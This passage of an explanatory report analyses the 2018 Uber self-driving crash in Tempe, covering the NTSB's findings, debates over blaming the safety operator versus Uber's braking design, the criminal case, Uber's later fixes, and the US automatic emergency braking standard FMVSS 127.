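In Finding 5, its main finding on braking, the NTSB criticised the part of Uber's design that "precluded braking in emergency situations only when a crash was unavoidable". Its analysis shows that it was objecting to the ban on emergency braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, which it found had made testing on public roads more dangerous. The wording could be misread to mean that Uber should have prevented braking in more situations.

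The finding does not cover the pause itself, which the board accepted "may be reasonable from a technical perspective". The board objected to combining the pause with the ban, but it did not include that objection in its findings. No finding mentions the jerk limit.

Oddly, the board's clearest criticism was of the ban on mitigation braking, the restriction that, taken alone, made the least difference to Herzberg. By the estimates in the previous section, lifting only that ban would have reduced the impact speed by about 0.2 mph. Removing the pause and the jerk limit together would have reduced it by 21 mph.

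The board may have been thinking about test cars in general. With more time left after the pause, mitigation braking could make a large difference, so a rule can be dangerous even if it did little harm in one crash. Finding 5 fits this reading because it states that the design increased the risks of testing, whereas other findings state that Uber's poor oversight and its failure to deal with inattentive operators *contributed to the crash*.

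The board used the same cautious wording for Volvo's systems, writing only that they might have prevented the crash or greatly reduced the impact speed. In Finding 7, it said that switching them off without fully replacing them "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risks of testing. Volvo's simulation and the track test suggest that the systems would probably have done one or the other, so there was a reasonable case for calling their absence a contributing factor.

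Engineers use *redundancy* to mean backups that can prevent harm when something else fails. Suppose three safeguards fail independently, and a hazard gets past each one time in ten. It gets past all three one time in 1,000. If a company removes two of them, the hazard gets through one time in ten, even though the remaining safeguard works as well as before.

In finding 6, the board applied this idea to unfinished software. It expected a developmental system to fail, so the danger depended on the company's safeguards for those failures. On that view, Uber could reasonably test software that misidentified pedestrians, and perhaps even pause its braking, if something else protected the pedestrians. By March 2018, the vehicle operator was the only remaining safeguard that could stop the car.

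### Probable cause and contributing factors

The National Transportation Safety Board determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three failings to the group's inadequate safety culture.

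A *safety culture* is the set of shared attitudes and habits that shape how an organisation manages danger. The board gave specific examples from Uber ATG, which had no corporate safety plan, no separate safety department and few people with a background in safety management. Uber ATG had a policy of testing operators for drugs after a crash, but did not test Vasquez. A police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no signs of impairment. According to Beene and Levin, the group relied on company-wide values such as "do the right thing". Uber replied that it had safety policies and procedures, though not a formal plan.

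These failings are relevant to the braking decision because somebody should have considered the combined effect of removing the second operator and restricting the software's braking. Either change might have seemed acceptable to the people making it if they assumed the other safeguard was still there. In a formal risk assessment, Uber's staff would have considered what would happen if the software recognised a pedestrian late while the only operator was looking away. The published findings don't show whether anybody at Uber considered this.

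The board also named two contributing factors outside the company: the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. A blood test found methamphetamine at a level that, in the board's view, strongly indicated she was impaired.

The board was less certain whether the drug explained what she did. It could not tell whether Herzberg failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down for her, as sober pedestrians also do. In Finding 3, the board stated only that her decision to cross was *possibly* due to the effects of drugs. In its statement of probable cause, it dropped this caution and called her "the impaired pedestrian".

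Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the report but added his own statement. He refused to call the event an accident because he considered everything about it predictable except the exact time and place. He blamed Uber and its operator, as well as Herzberg and the federal highway safety agency, and wrote that Uber should have followed the rule "Trust but verify" by checking the video from its cars.

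Landsberg expected some people to accuse him of blaming the victim, and replied that everyone has some responsibility for their own safety. He pointed out that over 70% of pedestrian deaths happen away from junctions and nearly 75% happen in darkness. He used these figures to show that Herzberg had taken a well-known risk, but they are at least as damaging to Uber, because a company that tests cars at night should expect to encounter pedestrians in the dark and away from junctions. Uber's software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk.

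### The case against the operator

The argument for holding Vasquez primarily responsible is that Uber had trained her to watch the road and forbidden her to use a phone. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a reprint of a WIRED article about her, describes a poster in Uber's garage that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the warning "It Can Wait". She could also take control at any moment by touching the brake, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

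The safety operator's job existed because the software was unreliable. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the court in 2023, according to NHPR. On this view, the software's mistakes were no defence, because Uber paid the operator to watch for them.

### The case against the design

Marc Green, the human-factors consultant, thinks the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. The investigators explained at length that people monitor reliable automation badly and that Uber had given Vasquez that job. Yet they named her lapse as the probable cause and Uber's decisions as contributing factors. Green suggests comparing how much time and knowledge each party had to prevent the death. Uber had months or years to prepare and could have consulted the research, whereas Vasquez had a few seconds.

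Uber deliberately chose to remove the second operator and leave the videos largely unchecked. Green also sees Vasquez's reduced vigilance after 72 uneventful laps as a natural response to those decisions, not a choice. He reports that an Uber whistleblower similarly told a Tempe detective that the company had set Vasquez up to fail.

Her defenders can therefore accept that she broke the rules and still argue that someone was bound to break them. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, told the court, "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen." Uber knew that operators used their phones, because its own reviews had caught 18 of them doing so in the previous year.

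But an employer may be able to predict that some of its 254 operators in a city will use their phones, even though each operator is free not to. Similarly, a shop that leaves its till open can expect thefts, but the thief is still responsible. The comparison is imperfect, because hours of monotonous work don't turn people into thieves, and Vasquez had no wish to hurt anyone. Still, it shows that more than one party can be responsible for a predictable failure. Uber's design made inattention both likely and dangerous, and Vasquez was much less attentive than fatigue alone would have made her.

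Green's stronger claim, that her looking away had no effect on the outcome, is harder to accept. He argues that most ordinary drivers would have failed to avoid a person in dark clothes crossing an unlikely part of the road. The police visibility test was imperfect, and Green rejects the police's methods. But even by the NTSB's cautious calculation, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. Many drivers can react that quickly if they can see the hazard.

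Green's claim that most attentive drivers would have hit Herzberg also weakens his case against Uber, because he names the company's failure to prevent complacency as one of the two main causes of the crash. If he is right, keeping operators attentive would probably not have saved her. Uber's main failing would then be its choice to rely on human eyesight in the dark when its lidar could detect her without street lighting and Volvo's brakes could stop the car. That would be a strong criticism of action suppression, but it is not the one Green emphasises.

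### Does "probable cause" mean blame?

Part of the disagreement is over the phrase "the probable cause of the crash". The NTSB does not assign blame, but most people would take the phrase to mean whoever was most at fault. NHPR, for example, reported that the NTSB had found Vasquez's failure to be the "main cause".

Green thinks investigators use "probable cause" as a technical term for the event immediately before an accident, and call earlier events contributing factors. If so, he argues, the NTSB applied the rule inconsistently. Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure to predict her path also came immediately before the impact, yet the statement of probable cause doesn't mention the software's failure. He cites Holden's 2009 review of 27 NTSB accident investigations, in which the board gave a human cause for 26 of the accidents. That figure could reflect a bias towards blaming the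 last person involved, but it could also mean that people made serious mistakes in most of those accidents.

Green overstates how much the NTSB blamed Vasquez. He writes that the board called her the sole cause, but it named five contributing factors and found that Uber's safety culture had contributed specifically to her long distraction. He also quotes "Automation complacency!" as the NTSB report's explanation of her behaviour, but the phrase comes from Landsberg's separate statement, and Landsberg also used it about Uber's managers.

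The board's recommendations suggest that it thought changing organisations was the better way to prevent another crash. It made six recommendations: two to the federal highway safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials, and one to Uber, which it asked to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety. None concerned how individual operators should behave. The board also made no recommendation about braking, since Uber had already changed its design.

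### Operators as crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people and automated systems work together, named the pattern that Green describes. A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation, even though that person had limited control over what the technology did.

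Elish introduced the idea two years before Herzberg's death, drawing on earlier accidents, including those at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 and on an Air France flight in 2009. In the published version, Elish (2019) argues that news coverage draws attention to operators with limited knowledge and control, and away from the automated parts of a system and the people who control them. The journalist John Naughton applied the term to Uber's safety driver in *This morning’s Observer column*.

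Police released footage of the crash that shows Vasquez looking down, then up in shock. Green points out that it could not show the uneventful laps or the decision to remove her colleague. It also could not show action suppression, so a viewer sees a woman who failed to brake and cannot tell that the software had also recognised an emergency and was waiting for her to act.

Elish's concept fits what Vasquez knew better than what she could control. She did not know that the software had detected a hazard until an alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. But unlike an operator whose machine does not respond, she could have stopped the car by pressing the brake. The concept explains why the public might blame an operator too much, but it is not enough to determine how much blame Vasquez deserved.

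Some commentators base her defence on the level of automation. The usual scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). At Level 3, the car drives itself but may signal the person to take over, and the person does not have to watch the road until then. Green treats Uber's car as Level 3 and argues that its signal came far too late. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, also places the car at Level 3 and questions whether anybody could reasonably respond instantly.

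Uber required its operators to watch the road continuously and to act without waiting for an alert. The lack of a timely alert was a serious fault in Uber's design and would be a good argument on behalf of someone who had bought a Level 3 car, but it did not give Vasquez permission to look away.

### Mapping the decisions behind the crash

Safety researchers have tried to analyse the crash without choosing one main cause. *Models and methods for collision analysis*, from a project to develop a road collision investigation branch in the UK, applied eight methods of accident analysis to Herzberg's death and recommended one called AcciMap. This method produces a diagram with government decisions at the top, company decisions below them, and the people and equipment at the scene near the bottom. Arrows show how each decision or event led to others.

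One chain of causes might start with Arizona's decision not to review Uber's test plans. Because nobody outside the company had to approve its safeguards, Uber could combine two operators' jobs into one and restrict emergency braking without explaining how the two changes would work together. An operator working alone could then look at a phone without a colleague noticing. When the software recognised Herzberg late, it relied on an operator who was not watching. A second chain might lead from the brick path on the median to where Herzberg crossed.

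Stanton and Salmon drew a full diagram of the influences on the collision in *Actor Map and AcciMap*. They write that the approach moves attention away from the driver and pedestrian to wider influences that were necessary for the collision. This is useful because each arrow marks a place where somebody could have intervened. But Vasquez's distraction may have been necessary too, and a diagram of necessary conditions does not rank them by importance or fault. A city that laid decorative bricks and a company that withheld braking may both appear on it, although few people would hold them equally responsible.

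### The settlement and the decision not to prosecute Uber

Herzberg's daughter and husband settled with Uber within eleven days of the crash, before the NTSB had published anything about the braking. Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018) quotes their lawyer, Cristina Perez Hesano, as saying that "the matter has been resolved". She did not disclose the terms, and Uber declined to comment, according to Vanian's *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (2018). The settlement meant that the family would not ask a civil court to decide whether Uber had been negligent in withholding emergency braking.

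Tempe police concluded in 2018 that the crash was "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). Green explains in *Death By Uber Part 2* that this mattered to the criminal case because, if nobody in the driver's seat could have avoided Herzberg, Vasquez's distraction did not cause her death, and prosecutors would have had no basis for charging Vasquez with her death.

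The Maricopa County Attorney's office, which covers Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it asked Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, to decide on charges. In a one-page letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She did not explain her reasoning or mention the brakes, the missing second operator or the warnings that Uber's executives had received.

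The letter therefore does not show whether Polk thought that Uber's design was reasonable or only that no crime could be proved. A company can make a bad engineering decision, and even owe damages for it, without committing a crime. The public did not learn about action suppression until eight months after the letter, which does not show how much Polk knew about it.

She thought the video of the collision probably did not show accurately what had happened. To assess the evidence against the operator, she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, given the lighting and the car's speed. She then returned the case to Maricopa County for a decision about Uber's former operator. The county attorney's office had a conflict of interest because it had once worked with Uber, but clearing the company had removed that conflict.

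This arrangement acknowledged the conflict, but it was unlikely to satisfy people who suspected that Arizona wanted to protect a new industry. Green writes on his website, Visual Expert, that some people saw the decision not to blame Uber as economic. He cites no direct evidence for this beyond a 2022 article, and Polk's letter neither supports it nor rules it out.

### The charge against Vasquez and her plea

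Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, two and a half years after the crash. Streetsblog (2020) reported that street safety advocates disliked the charge because they wanted responsibility shared with Uber, Volvo and the people who had designed the road. The case against Volvo seems the weakest of the three, since its own safety system was off, but leaving out Uber was harder to justify given the NTSB's findings.

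Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, so the case never went to trial. Judge David Garbarino of the Maricopa County Superior Court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Rachel Mitchell, by then the Maricopa County Attorney, called the sentence appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors.

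To convict the operator of negligent homicide, Arizona prosecutors would have had to prove that her criminal negligence caused Herzberg's death. She instead pleaded guilty to endangerment, which means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of death or injury, whether or not any harm results. Her plea therefore established that she had created a serious risk, but it did not require a court to decide whether an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg or how much of the blame belonged to Uber.

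A jury also never had to decide what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone resting on her right knee, while the television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. This differs from what she had told the NTSB about both phones, and it fits poorly with the finding that she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console.

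Prosecutors also charged the driver in a later crash involving automation. In December 2019, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. NHPR reports that prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what observers believed was the first felony case against a motorist using partial automation. Unlike that driver, who was using a product on an ordinary journey, Vasquez was working in a car whose software her employer had programmed to wait for her to intervene.

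## How Uber turned emergency braking back on

Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. The company said it would keep its cars off the roads until it had finished internal and external safety reviews and made the necessary improvements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018). One of the internal review's many recommendations, listed in the NTSB's working paper on operations, was that test cars carry an independent system to brake automatically in common situations where a collision is imminent. Uber's Volvos already had such a system, but the company had been turning it off whenever the automated driving system (ADS) was driving.

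Uber brought the cars back gradually. In July 2018, employees began driving them manually in Pittsburgh, with a colleague in the passenger seat to note anything of interest, according to Engadget's *Uber resumes self-driving car tests, but only in manual mode* (2018). The ADS drove on a public road again on 20 December, nine months after the crash. The Drive's *Uber Self-Driving Cars Are Back on Public Roads Since Fatal Crash* reported that Uber was using two cars, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. The cars would run only on weekdays, in daylight and in good weather, according to the Associated Press's *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018).

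The NTSB's reports give these differences between the two test programmes:

| | March 2018 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before emergency braking | One second | None |
| Braking to soften an unavoidable collision | No | Yes |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's FCW and AEB while the ADS drives | Off | On |
| An object's earlier positions when its label changes | Discarded | Kept |
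| Goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk | Not available | Available |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on the operator's attention | Occasional review of video | Live alarm and report to a supervisor |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

### Braking sooner and more sharply

Uber removed action suppression in stages. It told the NTSB that it first shortened the pause to less than a second, tested the effect, and then dropped the pause altogether. The NTSB does not give the intermediate lengths or the results of those tests.

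Uber also let deceleration build up four times as fast. It now reaches 7 m/s² in 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35 seconds, down from 1.4 seconds. The NTSB mentions no change to the 7 m/s² cap, so the estimates here assume that Uber kept it. At 45 mph, the higher jerk limit shortens the stopping distance from 42 metres to 32, and at 25 mph from 16 metres to 11. Removing the one-second pause shortens it by about twice as much, 20 metres at 45 mph and 11 at 25 mph.

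These rules would have helped Herzberg even if the software had still recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The table shows results for the Tempe crash under the new limits with three lengths of pause, calculated the same way as the earlier estimates.

| Pause before braking | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| One second | 39 mph |
| Half a second | 32 to 33 mph |
| None | 22 to 23 mph |

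Removing the second half of the pause reduces the impact speed more than removing the first half, because a car that has already slowed takes longer to cover the last few metres and so has more time to brake. Cutting the impact speed from 39 mph to 23 mph lowers a pedestrian's average risk of death from a little over 40% to about 10%, according to Tefft.

So the new braking rules would probably have saved her even if the software had been no better at recognising objects. It is much harder to settle whether the March software could have used those rules without constantly stopping for shadows.

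### Volvo's brakes as a backup

Uber addressed both of its stated reasons for shutting off Volvo's systems. It moved its own radars to a frequency that did not interfere with Volvo's, and the NTSB reports that they still worked effectively. Uber and Volvo also agreed which system would take priority if both commanded the brakes at once. The priority depends on the circumstances at that moment, but the NTSB does not explain how.

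City Safety could slow the car by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, so in principle it could stop the car by itself from Uber's new maximum of 25 mph. It also had its own way of recognising people, so it might detect a pedestrian whom Uber's software had labelled as something else. The NTSB concluded that keeping City Safety on reduced the risk of testing.

These changes did not require Uber's software to get better at telling real hazards from false ones, so they are the strongest evidence that Uber did not have to test with so little emergency braking. The NTSB does not suggest that either fix relied on technology unavailable before the crash. It also does not say how much work the fixes took, and Uber did that work while its fleet was off the road.

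### Two people and a live alarm

Uber replaced its vehicle operators with "mission specialists", who had more training and a larger role in developing the system. Route Fifty (2018) reported that the company had laid off about 100 safety drivers in Pittsburgh and San Francisco and replaced them with about 55 specialists. In a letter of 10 February 2020, Uber (2020) wrote that it aimed for the specialists to spend roughly half their working time outside the car.

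Two specialists now rode in each car. The one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The other entered the tags on the tablet and also kept watch. Templeton's Brad Ideas post *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* had called the on-screen work inappropriate for someone alone in the car. Uber also limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. Operators in Tempe had been allowed ten hours of driving.

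The NTSB considered Uber's use of two people at 25 mph cautious, since Pennsylvania's guidance accepted one at that speed. Route Fifty, however, reported that the state required two people at 25 mph or more. If so, Uber deserves less credit for the second person.

A new camera system monitored the specialist in the driver's seat. If she looked away from the road for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to her supervisor, who then checked the video. Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds on her first lap, so this system would have flagged her well before the crash. It might also have made her look up during the final glance. A chime three seconds into that glance would have left her about three seconds to react, and an attentive driver needed to be braking fully by about 1.2 seconds before impact. The report to the supervisor probably matters more, because an operator is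 less likely to start watching a television show if she knows her supervisor will be told about every long glance.

Uber also let any employee report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop. Together with the second person and the much smaller operation, this came close to the three remedies Robbie Miller had proposed in his email five days before the crash.

By the earlier formula for when a car should brake, better operators strengthen the case for withholding emergency braking, because they are more likely to catch whatever the software lets through. Uber instead improved its operators and its emergency braking at the same time. The formula takes the operator's reliability as known, but Uber had just learned how badly it had overestimated that reliability, so it had good reason not to depend on it again.

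### The simulated crash

NTSB investigators asked Uber how the changes would have affected the Tempe crash. Uber ran a simulation with its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software would also have predicted that she would cross into the car's path, started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, and avoided her.

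Uber's simulation is better evidence in one respect than Volvo's simulation of City Safety, which assumed ideal sensors. According to the NTSB's working paper, Uber used the sensor data from the crash, so the new software had to interpret the same readings that the old software had misinterpreted. Those readings are valid until the simulated car brakes, because until then it follows the real car's path. After that, its sensors would have detected Herzberg from positions the real car was never in, but the software had already recognised her by then.

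The result is still weak evidence about new software in general, because Uber's engineers knew which crash their software had to avoid and had changed the two path-prediction features that failed in that crash. A fair test would include many pedestrians whose movements the engineers had not studied.

The simulation also provides almost no evidence about emergency braking. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 76 metres away and could have stopped by braking at less than 3 m/s², well within Uber's old limits. The software would therefore not have detected an emergency, and the old one-second pause would not have begun. The simulated car would have avoided Herzberg even with action suppression still in place. Uber's result supports its changes to recognition and path prediction, but it does not show whether the new software could safely brake hard at short notice.

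### Did false alarms increase?

Uber had introduced the pause because it feared false alarms, so removing it could have made the cars brake hard for no reason. Uber told investigators that this had not happened at speeds of up to 25 mph. A footnote in both NTSB reports adds that hard braking for falsely detected emergencies had not increased.

The footnote's claim is more informative. Removing the one-second pause lets the car brake for false detections that would have disappeared before the pause ended, though it does not make false detections more common. If hard stops did not increase, either such brief false detections were rare on the loop or the software improved enough to offset them. The working paper allows for the second explanation, since it describes the result of removing the pause "coupled with other technical and operational changes".

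Neither report gives the number of false alarms, the miles driven or the period that Uber used for comparison. The number of miles matters because a short test can miss a rare event. If an event never happens in *n* independent miles, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n* per mile. At that rate, about one test in twenty would record no events. If Uber's cars had driven 10,000 miles without a false emergency stop, for example, the true rate could still be one every 3,300 miles. At that rate, the fleet would have made about 300 violent, unnecessary stops in the roughly one million miles it drove over four months in late 2017.

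Miles on a one-mile loop are also far from independent. The cars pass the same trees, signs and parked cars on every lap, so engineers soon find whatever confuses the software there and can fix it. By the thousandth lap, engineers learn little about how the software would handle a new road. Uber was still using the same loop in August 2019, eight months after testing resumed.

Low speed also makes the task easier. Under the new limits, a car at 25 mph needs 11 metres to stop, about a third of what it needs at 45 mph, so it can wait until an object is much closer before deciding to brake. Lidar sends out its pulses at fixed angles, so an object at a third of the distance returns about nine times as many, which gives the software much more detail to judge from. The software also doesn't have to predict the object's movement as far ahead.

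False stops also do less harm at 25 mph. In the earlier example of a distracted driver following one second behind, the second car hits the test car at about 30 mph if both start at 45 mph. If both start at 25 mph, it hits at about 22 mph with roughly half the energy, which is still a nasty collision.

### Could Uber have done this earlier?

Within nine months of the crash, Uber had removed the pause, allowed mitigation braking and turned Volvo's systems back on. It apparently kept the 7 m/s² cap, which the NTSB had also criticised for falling short of full braking. These changes suggest that a developmental car did not have to withhold emergency braking. Some of the changes, such as a second person in the car and a lower top speed, needed no new technology, and Uber's cars had carried two people until the autumn before the crash.

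But Uber changed the braking rules, recognition software, speed, route and staffing together, so its good results could have come from any of them. According to the working paper, Uber had planned some of the technical changes before the crash, so part of the improvement might have happened anyway. The published evidence doesn't show that the March 2018 software could have braked freely at 45 mph in Tempe without causing rear-end collisions.

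Uber could have checked whether the pause was necessary by replaying recordings from its test drives through the March software. It could have counted how often the software declared an emergency, how many of those emergencies were real, and how many vanished within a second. Few false alarms would have shown that the pause was unnecessary, while many would have supported the engineers' fears but also raised the question of why such software was driving at 45 mph with one person watching it.

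In March 2018, Uber could have driven more slowly, on fewer roads, and with two people in each car until it trusted the software to brake, instead of either withholding emergency braking or letting cars brake at full speed for every false alarm. It did roughly that in December, with a much smaller test programme of two cars on one mile of road, compared with 40 cars in Tempe alone before.

### Safety reports and the end of Uber ATG

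Uber published its first voluntary safety self-assessment, *A Principled Approach to Safety*, in November 2018. The Eno Center for Transportation (2018) noted that Uber, unlike the five other developers that had published self-assessments, released an outside review of its safety culture alongside its own. Safe Autonomy's *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), a post on a blog about self-driving car safety, praised the document for giving far more detail than usual.

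By June 2019, the group was also working on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Kenner (2019), in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*, listed five principles it would have to satisfy: the cars should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. A claim that emergency braking caused no extra false stops would belong in a safety case only if it came with the miles, counts and conditions behind it, which are missing from the NTSB's account. In August 2020, Uber updated its self-assessment and promised to publish more safety information, according to Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*.

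The NTSB thought Uber's organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. Uber had set up an independent safety department and expected to finish the safety management system that the board had asked it to complete by 2024. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving group to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

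## How later rules and fleets balance false and missed braking

Uber decided on its own how to weigh false alarms against missed hazards. In 2018, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, had no mandatory standard for emergency braking even in ordinary cars. It adopted its first in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The standard, FMVSS 127, will require new cars and light trucks to have forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) that respond to both vehicles and pedestrians. As of early December 2026, it did not yet bind any carmaker, and NHTSA had just proposed delaying it by two years.

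Most new cars already have AEB because carmakers promised to fit it. NHTSA and the insurers' research body IIHS arranged a voluntary commitment in 2016, and the twenty carmakers that made it met its final target in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The commitment set a low standard. A system qualifies if it cuts the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, so a car that slows from 25 to 15 mph and then hits the vehicle in front passes. IIHS notes that many current systems perform far better.

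### What a car will have to do

FMVSS 127 requires much more. The table summarises the version in force in August 2026, taken from *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Hazard | Speeds at which AEB must work | Tests in which the car must not touch the target |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 6 to 90 mph | Stopped, slower and braking vehicles, at up to 50 mph with no help from the driver and up to 62 mph if the driver also brakes |
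| Pedestrian | 6 to 45 mph | Adult and child dummies, in daylight and in the dark |

In every test above 50 mph, the tester also presses the brake pedal one second after the car sounds its warning. This includes tests at 62 mph, the speed from which news reports usually say a car must be able to avoid the vehicle ahead. The tester represents a driver who responds to the alarm but may brake too gently, so AEB has to add the braking still needed. Uber's design also gave the operator one second, but without an alarm.

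The speed range for pedestrians would have covered the Tempe crash, since the test car was travelling at 43 to 44 mph. The dark tests take place in no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, whereas Mill Avenue had street lights. But the standard's list of test equipment includes no bicycle, and Herzberg's bicycle may have been one reason Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian.

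A car with Uber's one-second pause could probably pass some of these tests. When the vehicle ahead is stopped, the test begins five seconds from impact on a straight, empty track. At 50 mph that is 111 metres away, and a car braking within Uber's limits would need about 50 metres to stop. If the software recognised the target reasonably early, the car would stop in time without the software classifying the situation as an emergency, which is what triggers the pause.

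The pause would be more harmful in a test where the pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, because even good software recognises that hazard late. Uber had written its emergency procedure partly for this situation. FMVSS 127 includes such a test, and NHTSA corrected an error in it in November 2024.

### How the standard limits false braking

FMVSS 127 also limits braking for hazards that do not exist. In its false-activation tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver. In one test, the car approaches a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. The plate is safe to drive over, but metal reflects radar strongly, so a crude system may mistake it for an obstacle. In another test, the car drives between two parked vehicles.

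At 0.25 g, a car loses about 5.5 mph every second. The limit allows mild mistaken braking but not hard braking, which is close to Brad Templeton's suggestion that Uber's car should have braked moderately while it checked the hazard. The Tempe car lost nearly 3 mph during the one-second pause because it was slowing for a turn. Braking at 0.25 g would have taken off about 5.5 mph. If full braking had followed the pause, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 32 mph with the 0.25 g braking, compared with 36 mph without it.

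These tests include very few of the things that can fool a sensor. Lorry drivers have told regulators that AEB reacted to the shadow of an overpass and to guardrails on a bend, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line. FMVSS 127 does not cover heavy lorries, but its test conditions would leave out both triggers. The car may not pass under any bridge or sign during a test, and nothing except the test equipment may stand within 7.4 metres of its path. These conditions make results repeatable, but they also remove ordinary roadside clutter.

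A few track runs also cannot show that false stops are rare. A system that braked needlessly once every 1,000 miles would very probably pass, even though its owner might experience a dozen violent stops a year.

The European Union and Japan, among others, use a different standard, UN Regulation 152. It requires carmakers to design AEB to avoid braking when no collision is imminent, and to demonstrate this to the authority that approves the car. The scenarios for false reactions include turning at a junction and driving round a bend with a stationary object beyond it. These are closer to what truckers complained about than the steel-plate test is. The UN rule is less demanding about missed hazards. It requires a car to avoid a stationary vehicle from only about 25 mph, while FMVSS 127 requires this from about 50 mph without help from the driver.

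The two approval systems partly explain the difference. Under the UN rule, an authority examines a type of car before the maker can sell it, so it can ask for evidence about situations that are hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they need tests with definite results to know whether they comply. A test with a steel plate of fixed size gives a definite result but reveals less about how the car behaves in traffic.

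### Why carmakers object

The main opponent of FMVSS 127 is the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and Hyundai. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report, the group's head, John Bozzella, argued that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and erratically, a concern similar to Uber's in 2017. The group also considers it unrealistic to require a car traveling at 62 mph to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead.

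Some of this follows from how stopping distance grows with speed. These figures assume a dry road, braking at 0.92 g and brakes that respond instantly:

| Speed | Distance to stop | Latest moment to brake for a stationary vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7 metres | 0.6 seconds before impact |
| 45 mph | 22 metres | 1.1 seconds |
| 62 mph | 43 metres | 1.5 seconds |

At higher speeds, the car has to decide earlier whether to brake, when the object is further away, the sensors provide less information, and the driver still has other choices. A sharp swerve of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds to move the car two metres sideways at any speed. At 25 mph, AEB can therefore wait until the driver can no longer steer round the obstacle. At 62 mph, it must brake about 0.6 seconds before that point to stop the car by itself, so it may brake hard when the driver was about to change lanes. The driver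 will experience this as a false alarm, even though the obstacle is real.

The argument is weaker for the tests above 50 mph, because the driver in those tests is already braking and has presumably chosen not to swerve. It also does not explain why a car should fail to detect a pedestrian in the dark at 30 mph, where better sensors and software would reduce both false and missed braking.

Carmakers have fought the standard for more than two years. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a summary by lawyers at Nelson Mullins, the Alliance and several manufacturers petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider it. In November, the agency granted small parts of their petitions but left the standard largely unchanged, which Bozzella called "a disastrous decision". On 17 January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the standard.

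Three days later, the incoming Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) then postponed the effective date of the agency's November amendments. The court paused the case in February 2025 at the government's request, and neither side has had to argue in court about how much false braking the standard would cause.

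### The proposed delay

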